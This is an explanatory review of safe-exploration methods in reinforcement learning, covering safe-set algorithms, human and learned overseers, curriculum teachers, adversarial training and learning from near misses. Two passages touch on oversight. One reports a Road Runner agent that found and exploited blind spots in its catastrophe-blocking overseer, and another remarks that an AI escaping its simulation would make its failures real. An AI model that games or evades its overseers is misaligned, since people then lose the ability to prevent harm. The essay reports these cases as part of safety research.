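A robot's safety usually depends on a whole sequence of actions, so the test should be of a policy rather than a single point. Three algorithms extend the idea by learning a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and tracking where the model is uncertain. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-authored the papers on all three and on GoOSE, so much of this evidence comes from one research group.

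As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start from a few safe policies and a collection of plausible models, meaning those that still fit the data. They add a new policy to the safe set if it is close enough to a known one:

worst-case cost of the known policy + largest possible difference in cost between the two ≤ budget.

The agent first picks the safe policies whose paths pass through the situations it understands least. Its observations there rule out some of the models that predict danger, so more policies count as safe. It starts pursuing reward only after a fixed number of episodes. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never expand the safe set far enough to include the best policy.

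ActSafe's theory assumes that the world responds smoothly to actions, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that a Gaussian process with known settings can describe the dynamics. Under these conditions, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected safety cost within the limit, and after finitely many episodes the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that relied on its average model did incur them, although it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and first collected data for 200,000 steps during which safety did not count. It then broke the safety limits far less than competing methods. Anyone using this approach would still have to accept failures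 during those first 200,000 steps or collect the data where failures do no harm.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, protect the agent with a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on existing data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has used 2. If the estimate for a bold action is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the cautious policy takes over immediately. (The real calculation also discounts later costs.)

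SOOPER plans its bold actions inside its world model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The agent then receives only the reward that policy is guaranteed to collect from there, which gives it an incentive to find safe routes with higher reward. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. The agent therefore explores while doing useful work, and SOOPER can bound the reward lost over the whole of learning, whereas ActSafe's guarantee covers only the reward of the final policy.

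The proof needs assumptions like ActSafe's, and a cautious policy that is safe under every model initially considered plausible. It also assumes that the best policy stays strictly below the cost limit, whereas the best policy in Fan and colleagues' setting reaches the limit. In practice, though, the gap below the limit can be arbitrarily small.

The team also tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing a new action 60 times a second. They started with a policy from a simulator and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice the reward of its initial policy, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout.

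Finding the exact worst plausible model is usually too hard. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one. If the sample is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth. For example, if each random model has a 1% chance of being close enough, 459 models give a 99% chance that at least one is. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, reaching the same 99% takes about 4.6 million models. In their theorem, the required number can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state, though they report that far fewer models suffice in practice.

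Their agent maximizes reward without an exploration bonus, but its planned path must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the agent follows it. When no safe policy meets the requirement, there is little left to learn safely and exploration stops. The proof covers safety in every episode and near-optimal reward at the end, where "near-optimal" is relative to the policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. On the line from 0 to 1, if the hazard ended at 0.8 and the best position were 0.9, the agent would never reach it.

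In their own test on a race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks and first trained the agent on recorded drives. They measured cost as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the obstacle. Over three random seeds, the agent improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs.

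These results on real machines are encouraging, but a small car bumping into a tyre is far less serious than a catastrophe. The guarantees concern expected cost, so if a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is within the limit. Both 2026 papers list stricter limits on individual states as future work, along with learning without resets between episodes.

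### A person who blocks the fatal action

A person may recognize a dangerous move on sight even when nobody can write down a safety margin or a slope limit. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human overseer watch an agent learn to play Atari games. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. Each blocked attempt provided an example of danger without an accident. The researchers used these examples to train a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the overseer's decisions, and it then replaced the overseer permanently.

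Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the team chose some outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle too near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The human oversight lasted 4.5 hours. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents then learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, roughly 50 times lower than the 0.005 for an agent without oversight. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

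A comparison agent shows why the protection had to be permanent. A person blocked its catastrophic actions at first too, but after that it was only penalized heavily for them. In all three games it went on causing catastrophes, at a low rate that did not appear to be falling to zero. The researchers traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Its attempts stopped only when the researchers both turned off learning and had the agent always choose its most probable action. While it was still learning, the agent had to keep making the mistake to remember to avoid it, whereas the Blocker kept working because it no longer changed.

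An agent that earns reward by getting past the Blocker is, in effect, searching for the Blocker's mistakes. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level and collect more points than it could on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker had probably never been trained on a death like this. The team spent 20 minutes correcting errors in its training labels, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

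Human time is the other difficulty. The hours needed equal the time per decision, multiplied by the number of decisions per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed for training. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 decisions. With an agent that careful from the start, the same training would have taken about 110 days. Dangerous examples are again scarce, but with a guard in place, a reckless agent becomes more useful than a careful one because it quickly provides examples of what to block. Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early on.

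### Teachers that step back

The slope limit fails at abrupt changes, such as the edge of a puddle. These are common in driving, where a small change in steering can decide whether a car passes an obstacle or hits it. A year after GoOSE, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) set out to do without the smoothness assumption in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*. Their automatic teacher moves the student back to a safe state whenever the student enters one of a set of trigger states. The teacher can do this without knowing how to do the task, just as a parent who can't ride a bicycle can catch a child who is falling off one.

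For full protection, the trigger states must surround the failure set so that the student cannot jump past them in a single step. The student must also learn not to depend on rescues, so training enforces a limit on them. The teacher has several kinds of rescue and learns, by observing a series of students, which to use first and when to switch.

In a simulated Moon landing, students with the best sequence of rescues crashed 1.6 times on average during training, compared with 1,228.8 times for students without a teacher. The loss in later performance was small given how many crashes the rescues prevented. On their own after training, the protected students landed successfully 88.4% of the time and crashed 10.5% of the time, compared with 90.1% and 7.9% for the unprotected students.

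The wrong protection led to much worse results. Students whose teacher always used the tightest funnel around the landing pad crashed only once on average in training, but they saw little of the space outside the funnel and crashed in 30% of landings once the teacher was gone. In a second task, students had to cross a grid dotted with holes in the ice. A teacher that sent them back to the start after each mistake kept them from exploring far enough to find the goal. A teacher that moved them back a single step let them find it, but they got used to recovering from errors that would be fatal without help. The best teacher moved students back one step until they could reach the goal, then switched to sending them back to the start.

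Similar ideas now work on real robot arms. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A learned scheduler chose between the arm's own policy and two kinds of automatic help, one steering the arm back toward a demonstrated path and the other running a scripted sequence of movements. The scheduler withheld help at regular intervals to test what the arm could do alone. It lengthened these unaided periods after repeated successes and shortened them when the arm strayed too far or triggered a safety stop.

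The human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for an established method that relies on a human operator, and the average success rate rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. A person could still take over in an emergency. Many of the interventions were meant to stop the arm from wasting time, so the drop in human effort is better evidence that automatic help can replace an operator than that it can prevent serious accidents.

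### Does the guard have to know the danger already?

One objection is that this protection requires the very knowledge the agent is supposed to learn. A guard already needs information about where the danger is to step in at the right time, and engineers could build that information into the agent instead.

A guard can often work with much less knowledge than the agent eventually needs. The Moon-landing teacher used the craft's position, tilt and vertical speed, and had no information about how to land. Saunders and colleagues' overseer did not have to be good at the games. A guard's limit can also be stricter than necessary and still be useful, as the 25-degree limit was for a rover that could manage 30 degrees. The safe-set methods can start with as little as one safe policy and some limits on how the world behaves, and the agent learns the rest itself, which is consistent with the impossibility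 results.

The objection is stronger when the harm becomes unavoidable well before it happens. Saunders and colleagues considered only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. To keep the delivery robot from falling down the stairs when the floor is wet, a person has to intervene while it is still more than a metre away, so that person must already know the stopping distance the robot was meant to learn.

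A guard that intervenes early, like a cautious mentor, also keeps the learner from finding the boundary. If it always stops the robot two metres from the stairs, the robot gets no near misses, and its examples labeled "dangerous" come from places where it could still have braked in time. This matters less for the safe-set methods, because the agent can tell from their graded measurements how much room it has.

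A guard also can't help with a hazard it doesn't recognize, as in the corner of the Road Runner screen. Recovery RL, which adds a separate policy for getting out of danger, learns where danger begins from data collected in advance. Saunders and colleagues mention that such data could come from letting an agent seek out catastrophes in a simulation before it enters the real environment.

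## The case for failing on purpose where failure is cheap

In a search along a line for a hazard's edge, bisection took ten probes and failed five times, while creeping forward took 717 probes and failed once. If each probe takes a minute and each failure adds F minutes of repairs, creeping forward takes 717 + F minutes and bisection takes 10 + 5F. Bisection is faster whenever repairs take less than about three hours per failure. In a simulator, where a crash needs only a restart, bisection is much faster.

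Failing on purpose is easy to confuse with other kinds of "risk-seeking exploration", such as preferring gambles or being optimistic about unknown penalties, but each needs its own justification.

### A taste for gambles

An agent can be risk-seeking in the sense that it prefers a variable return to a steady one with the same average. A common way to express this is to score a policy by

(1/b) log E[exp(bR)],

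where R is the return, E is the average over everything that might happen, and b sets the attitude to risk. *CurveRL* (2026) traces this family of objectives to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. As b approaches 0, the score becomes the ordinary average. A positive b gives extra weight to high returns and a negative b to low ones.

An even gamble on winning or losing 10 points is worth 0 on average. At b = 0.1, exp(bR) is either 2.718 or 0.368. These average 1.543, and dividing the logarithm of that, 0.434, by 0.1 gives a value of about +4.3. At b = −0.1 the gamble is worth about −4.3, so a risk-averse agent would give up as many as 4.3 points to avoid it.

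If the possible loss is instead 1,000 points and the possible win is still 10, the risk-averse agent's valuation drops to −993, but the risk-seeking agent still values the gamble at +3.1. For the risk-seeking agent, exp(bR) is practically zero once a loss is large, so a larger loss hardly changes the score. A delivery robot with this objective might well take the shortcut past the stairs, and anything it learned about danger there would be a by-product.

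The risk-seeking objective makes more sense where bad outcomes do no harm. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used it to train language models on mathematics problems. A model that already favors one kind of solution rarely tries others, and ordinary training can strengthen that preference. In a toy version with 100 options, the learner began with a strong preference for one worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1.0. It found the best option only when b was 4 or above, and very large values slowed it down. On six mathematics benchmarks, the objective raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Wrong answers did not matter on this measure as long as one attempt was right, whereas a single mistake could harm the robot at the top of the stairs.

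### The benefit of the doubt

An agent can also take risks because it assumes an unfamiliar action is safe until it learns otherwise. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) argue for this approach when the agent starts with no known safe actions. Their algorithm estimates each action's safety cost, where anything above zero is a violation, and subtracts its uncertainty from the estimate.

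Suppose an action's estimated cost is 0.2, give or take 0.3. A pessimistic method such as GoOSE would use the upper end of that range, 0.5, and forbid the action. Wei and colleagues' agent uses the lower end, −0.1, and may try it. If a few trials shrink the uncertainty to 0.1, the lower end rises to 0.1, and the agent subtracts a penalty from the action's value. The penalty's multiplier is at least the number of the current episode, so the agent becomes steadily less likely to break a constraint it has learned.

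As with Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, the agent has to be able to survive its violations. But the total violation grows only with roughly the square root of the number of episodes, the slowest growth that any algorithm can guarantee in this setting. If violations add up to 10 over the first 100 episodes, they add up to about 100 over the first 10,000, and the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Wei and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with hazards where one move in ten goes astray. Over 1,000 episodes, it came to earn about as much reward as an agent that ignored the hazards, while running into them much less.

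In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) make the level of risk adjustable. Their agent starts with a safe but mediocre policy and adds random noise to its actions. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. If the noise leads the agent into an unfamiliar state, the original policy takes over until the agent returns to a familiar one.

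They tested the method on a simulated car that had to park in a garage behind an obstacle, with 500 trials per run. With σ at 0, the car never hit anything and never improved. At 0.0009 it improved slightly, still without a collision. At 0.09 it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned the highest total reward, but it collided 78.8 times per run on average, or in about one trial in six. At 0.9 it collided much more often and earned less.

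The car learned very little from those collisions because the algorithm updated its policy only from episodes that scored close to the best one so far and discarded the rest, including the failures. The collisions were a side effect of finding a better route. An agent meant to learn where danger begins has to keep its failures and study them.

### An adversary that hunts for failures

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a model in which trainers search for failures before the agent acts. The agent works through a series of real episodes, and a single real catastrophe counts as complete failure. Each episode produces a transcript, a record of what the agent observed and did. Before an episode, the trainers can show a judge any transcript, including an invented one, and ask whether it is catastrophic. The agent can't consult the judge during the episode.

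The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it ought to have been able to handle. For example, a robot that drives off the landing at full speed meets this condition, but one that somebody throws down the stairs does not.

In the ideal version, the trainers run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If they find a catastrophe, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1, let the agent learn from it, and search again. The real episode starts only when they find no catastrophes. A competent learner needs a limited number of corrections, so the process ends. But the search can be very large. If an agent can receive any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to check.

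Christiano therefore suggested replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second learning program that plays the part of the environment. If the agent does something catastrophic in a practice game, the adversary gets a reward of +1, the agent gets −1, and the count of consecutive clean games returns to zero. If the agent avoids catastrophe, the adversary gets −1 and the count goes up by one. Once the count reaches N, the agent is allowed a real episode. The games resume before every real episode, so an agent that has started to forget how to avoid catastrophe has a chance to relearn it.

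If the adversary could still cause a catastrophe in 1% of games, it would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. So 300 games without a catastrophe are good evidence that the agent is safe from that adversary. They are evidence about the real world only if the adversary can find whatever situations the world might produce. Christiano did not think the method could work on its own.

The model also requires that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever happens in the environment. The judge has to assess the agent's decision and not only the outcome, because otherwise an adversary could always win by making catastrophe unavoidable, for example by removing the floor. Assessing decisions becomes harder as agents become more capable, since a disastrous action may look harmless to a person. Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than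 the agent they judge.

*Online Learning 2* describes a simpler version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. The learner chooses from a fixed set of policies. In an exploration phase, it may pick catastrophic ones, because the consequences are simulated or human overseers only evaluate them. In deployment, it must then use one policy that almost never causes a catastrophe.

If one situation in a million is dangerous, a learner sampling at random would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Instead, it samples from a guess about where the danger lies. The guess can be poor, as long as it has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives each dangerous situation at least a known fraction of its true probability among dangerous situations. If that fraction is a tenth, each sample has at least a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and 29 samples are enough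 for the same 95% chance. The length of the exploration phase then depends on the quality of the guess rather than on how small a risk the designers will tolerate.

The guess has to contain a grain of truth for every policy in the set, which *Online Learning 2* says may be very hard to achieve. The two phases also have to stay separate. If an AI system can get out of its simulation, its failures in the exploration phase are no longer harmless.

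### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

Failure can be cheap outside a simulator too. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) wanted a drone to fly through cluttered rooms using only its camera. People demonstrating drone flight don't hit avoidable obstacles, so their flights contain no examples of what to avoid. Simulators were least realistic in the cluttered spaces that interested the researchers. So they deliberately flew an inexpensive hobby drone with a protective hull into objects.

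The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and chose another. In more than 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor settings, it collided 11,500 times, or about once every 13 seconds. After the first rounds, the researchers trained a policy on the data and let it fly the drone, so later collisions came from situations the policy could not yet handle.

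An accelerometer registered each impact, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Images from the first part of each flight counted as "keep going straight" and those from the last part as "don't". The researchers discarded the images from the middle and trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart. To steer, the drone gave the network the left part of its view, the whole view and the right part, and turned toward the side with the better score.

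The researchers compared it with a drone that flew the best available straight line, a drone that steered by distances another network estimated from a single camera image, and people who piloted the drone using its camera. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, in metres, over five flights in each setting.

| Setting | Straight line | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
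|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow corridor | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow corridor with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The crash-trained drone flew between two and nine times as far as the one that relied on estimated distances, and it beat the human pilots in both narrow corridors. It had trained in only two of the six settings, the office floor and the building entrance. It had hit glass before, and its advantage was greatest near the glass doors, which the distance estimates tended to place too far away.

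These are impressive results for such a simple method, but they don't isolate the value of crashing, because the comparison network differed in its training data, its task and its way of steering. The labels also contain little information about the boundary, since the last moment at which the drone could have turned away may well lie in the part of the flight that the researchers discarded. The network learned to recognize an obstacle close ahead, and the designers set the confidence threshold at which the drone stopped and turned.

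### Staged failures and a policy for escaping them

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use deliberate failures more sparingly, staging a limited number before the agent starts its task. They use these failures to train both a safety critic and a separate policy for returning the agent to safety. In the navigation tasks, they place the agent at various points and steer it into the nearest obstacle. In tasks where a robot arm must pull one block out from among others, they guide the gripper toward the block and add random movements once it is close, which makes it likely to knock something over.

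The critic learns a discounted probability of failure. Its value is 1 once the agent has failed. In any other state, it is the expected value at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.8 and a collision is certain in five steps, the value is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With six steps to go, it is 0.26. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore make the recovery policy take over five steps before the collision. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, the estimated danger spreads so widely that safe and unsafe states get nearly the same values.

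The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. Before each step it proposes an action, and if the critic's value for that action is over the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy is then trained as if its proposed action had led to the result. Without this relabeling, it would keep proposing the same dangerous action because it would not learn that the recovery policy replaces that action. In tests without relabeling, the agent rarely completed the task.

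The researchers measured the number of successes per violation. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best of five earlier methods. They also tested it on a surgical robot arm that had to bring its tip within two millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles, guided by an overhead camera. Over three runs, it scored three times as high as the next best method. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps of staged experience were enough for good performance. Leaving out the staged data hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and recovery policy once the task had begun.

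The agent still failed sometimes, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when it did. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. In some cases, failure may already have been unavoidable when the recovery policy took over. Poor recovery skills probably also contributed, because in the block tasks a recovery policy that planned ahead with a world model did much better than one that did not. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a person for help in such cases, which would work only if the warning came early enough.

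Later work deliberately creates failures on a larger scale. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains recovery policies for simulated robots over millions of steps, starting each episode in a randomized position that imitates the failures of a robot still learning its task. The recovery policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, remained unreliable. According to the paper, a learning robot can also end up in positions its designers never sampled, such as face down. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of work on robot arms, describes systems that automatically generate failures together with the actions that correct them. It also describes getting around the sampling problem by having an expert teacher supply corrections for the states the learner itself gets into.

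Other recent systems use failures in different ways. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses them to estimate how good or bad a situation is, but has the policy imitate only successful runs so that it doesn't copy the mistakes. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent controls robots by writing programs and turns each mishap into a rule for later programs. After the rear of one robot swung into a cabinet, the agent checked the whole area the base would sweep before every move. These mishaps were accidents, but minor ones, and a single bump was enough to produce a general rule.

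### Practicing rare hazards more often than they occur

Control over the training conditions also gives designers a direct answer to the scarcity of dangerous examples. They can make a rare hazard common in training. The agent will then see the world as more dangerous than it is, so they have to correct for the difference with importance weights:

weight = probability in reality / probability in training.

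Suppose the delivery robot meets a soapy landing in one episode in 1,000, and the designers put one in every second training episode. A soapy episode gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and an ordinary one gets 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. In 1,000 training episodes, the 500 soapy ones then count as one episode and the 500 ordinary ones count as 999, as in reality. But the robot has crossed a soapy landing 500 times instead of once, so if it fell on 40% of those crossings, the designers know its risk of falling there to within a few percentage points.

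The correction makes the robot's estimates accurate but doesn't make the robot more cautious, so a robot that maximizes average return will still take the shortcut past the stairs. To make it cautious, designers have to change what it maximizes, for example to the average return over the worst few percent of episodes.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a risk-averse goal can keep an agent from learning safe behavior. The usual method learns only from the worst episodes in each batch. With a batch of 400 and a cutoff of 5%, it uses 20 episodes and ignores 380. Greenberg and colleagues call the result "blindness to success". In their maze, a short path to the goal led past a spot where a guard sometimes demanded a heavy payment, and a longer path avoided the guard. During training, the standard risk-averse agent took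 the long path in up to half of its episodes. Those episodes went well, so they were never among the worst 5%, and the agent never learned to repeat them. Most of the episodes it did learn from were identical failures to reach the goal, so they didn't show it how to improve.

One solution is to separate bad luck from bad choices. The training program deliberately oversamples bad conditions, such as a guard who is present more often or charges more. The agent learns from all its episodes at first and only gradually narrows to the worst ones, so it sees good strategies tested under bad conditions. Both parts were necessary, because the agent still overlooked the long path with oversampling alone and preferred the short one with gradual narrowing alone.

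They also tested the method on a simulated car following an erratic driver. The driver chose a new action 20 times per episode and braked hard with a probability of only 0.002 each time, so about one episode in 25 contained an emergency stop. The training program learned to make emergency stops and turns more frequent. The resulting agent kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on average return had. Its average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the agents they compared it with. The method requires some control over the training conditions. A fifth of each batch came from ordinary conditions so that the program could detect new weaknesses in the agent.

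Importance weights can become extreme, and a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate training. Greenberg and colleagues therefore kept all weights between 1/5 and 5. Under that rule, a soapy landing would get a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.002, and the delivery robot would learn as if it met a soapy landing in one of every 11 episodes. This errs on the side of caution, but the correction can be far from exact in practice.

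### When cheap failures teach the wrong lesson

A serious objection to all these methods is that whatever makes a failure less harmful may also make it unlike the real one. Suppose a simulator gives the wet floor a friction coefficient of 0.2 when the real value is 0.1. At 1.5 metres per second, the simulated robot needs 57 centimetres to stop and the real one needs 1.15 metres. A robot that has learned when to brake by falling down the simulated stairs thousands of times will brake too late on the real floor, and further practice in the simulator will only make it more certain of its mistake. The designers could vary the friction during training, but they would have to suspect that friction was the problem, so their guess would need a grain of truth, as in *Online Learning 2*.

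Cheap hardware can have the same effect. Gandhi and colleagues' drone was light and could bounce off a wall. A heavy drone with the same network would probably have to turn away sooner, so an image taken at a safe distance for the light drone could show a point where the heavy one can no longer avoid a crash.

The objection is weaker when designers can reduce the harm without changing what leads up to it. For the delivery robot, they could wet a stretch of level corridor, put a strip of tape across it and count every crossing of the tape as a fall. The robot could then overshoot hundreds of times without damage, and its stopping distance would be the same as on a landing with the same grip. It would learn to predict and to react, but it wouldn't learn to recognize stairs, because its camera would have seen only tape. It could learn that safely from images of real staircases.

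This kind of substitution works best for simple physical hazards and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A foam dummy on a track doesn't behave like a pedestrian stepping in front of a car. Substitution also can't reveal hazards that designers haven't thought of, because someone has to choose which failures to stage. For both kinds of hazard, the most realistic examples come from accidents and narrow escapes that have already happened to others.

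## The case for learning danger from the failures and near misses of others

The delivery robot could learn about wet landings without driving onto one. Other robots of the same model may already have slid toward other staircases, and a person can often tell from a picture that a robot is in trouble. The learner can use such evidence without having any failures of its own, but it has to work out where the danger began in each case and avoid copying the mistakes it studies.

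### What a near miss isolates

A near miss is informative because it differs so little from a failure. If one robot crosses a dry landing slowly with an empty tray and another falls from a wet landing at full speed with a heavy load, the two cases differ in speed, water and weight. Any of these, or any combination of them, could explain the fall. The stop from 1.20 metres and the fall from 1.10 metres differ only in where the robot began to brake, so the braking point must explain the difference in outcome. Two cases that differ in n ways leave 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of causes, which is 31 for five differences and one for a single difference.

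Patrick Winston's doctoral work at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), applied this principle in a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example* describes his method in three steps. The program takes one known example as its definition, generalizes the definition to cover further examples, and then restricts it to exclude near misses, which are arrangements that just fail to qualify. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* works through the arch. If the top block no longer rests on the uprights, the arrangement is not an arch, so the program marks the support relations as essential. If everything is in place but the uprights touch, it is not an arch either, so the program learns that they must stand apart. Each lesson takes one example, which the lecturer contrasts with learning from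 10,000 trials.

Winston's near misses fall just outside the concept, whereas a near miss in safety falls just inside the set of acceptable outcomes. Either kind must be compared with a case on the other side of the boundary to be useful. Winston's program had a teacher who chose examples with a single relevant difference, and its descriptions already included relations such as "supports" and "touches". Accident records rarely contain pairs of cases that differ in only one relevant way, and they may omit the one quantity that mattered.

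### When a near miss counts as a success

A more basic problem with records of real operation is that they usually label each run by its outcome. Suppose the delivery robot approaches the stairs three times at 1.5 metres per second on the wet floor and brakes at a different point each time.

| Starts braking at | What happens | Label by outcome | Lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | Stops 1.85 m short | Success | 2.0 s |
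| 1.20 m | Stops 5 cm short | Success | 0.33 s |
| 1.10 m | Falls | Failure | 0 s |

The first two runs are equally good when judged by outcome. If the robot also earns reward for speed, the near miss may look like the best of the three, because late braking saves time.

People make the same mistake. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew seemed to take a lucky escape as evidence that the danger was small.

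The last column of the table shows how a graded measure can correct the label. Time to collision is the time left before impact if nothing changes speed or direction. For the robot, it is the distance to the top step divided by the current speed. In the near miss, it is lowest when the robot is about 11 centimetres from the step and still moving at 0.32 metres per second. By this measure, the near miss is much closer to the fall than to the early stop. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to work by Hayward in 1972 and notes that it takes little computation and needs no training data.

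Deciding which values of time to collision are dangerous is harder. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs at least 0.76 seconds to stop on the wet floor, but only 0.13 seconds on the dry floor. At double the speed, it needs 1.5 seconds on the wet floor. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) finds the same ambiguity on real roads. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for danger, except at very low values.

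Li, Zhong and colleagues train a model to judge which of two moments is more dangerous, so they don't have to choose a threshold. Some of the comparisons come from within recorded crashes and near-crashes, where danger grows as the event unfolds, and others compare these events with ordinary driving. They also use physics, since some changes to a scene, such as a shorter gap at the same speed, clearly make it more dangerous. A single label for a whole crash would treat a frame from several seconds before the impact the same as the impact itself.

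Their model gives each moment a risk score R. The probability that moment a is more dangerous than moment b is

1 / (1 + exp(R_b − R_a)),

so a difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded orderings as probable as possible, and it can tolerate some wrong comparisons. On two large collections of everyday driving recordings, the scores gave earlier and more precise collision warnings than established indirect measures did. They rank moments by danger but do not give the probability of a crash.

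Grading near misses is worthwhile because they are much more common than crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues report that SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers, captured hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. The relative error of a rate estimated from N independent events is about 1/√N, so it is 20% with 25 crashes and 2% with 2,500 near misses. However, the 2% error applies to the rate of near misses. To convert that into a crash rate, researchers need to know how many near misses occur per crash, which they can learn only from crashes.

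Li, Cao and colleagues propose adding a near miss to the training data when a model estimates that the probability of a crash exceeded some threshold. This would make better use of existing recordings, but it is partly circular, because if the model underestimates a hazard, the method will leave out the near misses that could correct the estimate.

### Demonstrators who steer close to obstacles

Researchers can ask demonstrators for near misses instead of waiting for them to happen. Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, point out that nobody can ask a demonstrator to risk injury or wreck a robot. They propose asking for "potentially dangerous" states instead, which the robot would have to pass through before reaching real danger. For a race car, these might be positions close to an obstacle.

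From such states and ordinary safe demonstrations, a neural network learns a barrier function, h. It should be positive in the demonstrated states and negative in the potentially dangerous ones. While the robot learns to imitate the demonstrations, the training program penalizes any action that breaks the condition

[h(next state) − h(current state)] / Δt + λ × h(current state) ≥ 0,

where Δt is the length of a step and λ sets how quickly the robot may approach the barrier. If λ × Δt is 0.2, h can fall by at most a fifth per step, from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and so on, and never reaches zero. This resembles the search along a line in which each step covered half the remaining distance, except that the margin now comes from other people's examples.

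Yang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with moving obstacles. In a racing task, the barrier lowered the collision rate from 0.58 to 0.49 with eight obstacles and from 1.00 to 0.80 with 16. In a drone task, the collision rate fell from 0.61 to 0.31. The agents reached their goals about as often as before, although the drone did so in only about a third of its flights. Collisions remained because the agents weighed the penalty against completing the task.

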